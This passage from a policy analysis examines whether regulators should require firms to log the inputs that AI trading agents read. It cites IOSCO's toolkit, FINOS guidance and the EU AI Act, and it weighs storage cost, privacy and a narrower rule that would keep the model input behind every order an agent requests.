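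The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body for market regulators, has published a toolkit that guides supervisors on AI in capital markets but does not bind firms. A law firm's summary on Mondaq lists record-keeping among the toolkit's areas of focus. The toolkit distinguishes systems that act only after a person approves, those that act unless a person objects, and those that act without human involvement. The invented agent bought A without human involvement, so a supervisor would have no approval record to examine. IOSCO also warns that the complexity of agents can make unwanted behaviour harder to detect.

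FINOS's voluntary guidance, which asks firms to record rejected alternatives when possible, comes closer to covering B than any of these official documents.

### Should the duty extend to what an agent reads?

The main argument for a wider logging duty is that supervisors cannot answer many of their questions about an agent from order records alone. Broker-dealers must act in their retail customers' best interest when they recommend a trade, and an ignored profit warning bears directly on whether they did. Only the firm or its model provider can show that the agent received the warning. The Oxford Law Blogs article similarly criticises the EU for relying on non-binding guidance on documenting algorithms, because the guidance is imprecise and supervisors cannot enforce it.

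Firms can fairly object, on grounds of equal treatment, that nobody requires human traders to record every article they read. But an agent's inputs are easier to record, because the harness already has the exact text it sends to the model, while a trader's reading leaves no complete record. Firms can also argue that existing duties are enough, because a firm that cannot justify a trade may already be in breach whether or not it kept the agent's inputs. That gives careful firms a reason to keep the inputs, but if a firm did not keep them, a supervisor will struggle to prove a breach.

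Storage cost is a weak objection to a duty to keep everything. For the fleet of 1,000 agents described earlier, storing five years of delivered text and basic log entries would cost about $4,300 a year. Privacy risk and legal exposure are stronger objections, because such a duty would give firms fewer ways to limit them.

The EU delayed the AI Act's logging duties partly because firms would have had to comply before standards existed, which would have raised their costs. A detailed logging duty for trading agents could cause the same problem if it took effect before regulators agreed on what counts as an input.

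Regulators could avoid much of this with a narrower rule that requires firms to keep the full model input behind every order an agent requests, including orders that the firm's own software blocks. This would preserve the profit warning and the blocked order for C, but firms would not have to keep what an agent read in runs where it requested no order. The rule would still miss B because it would not cover declined trades. Covering them would require a legal definition of when an agent has considered a trade, and firms could reasonably object to a duty that depends on what a model happens to write about its own deliberations.
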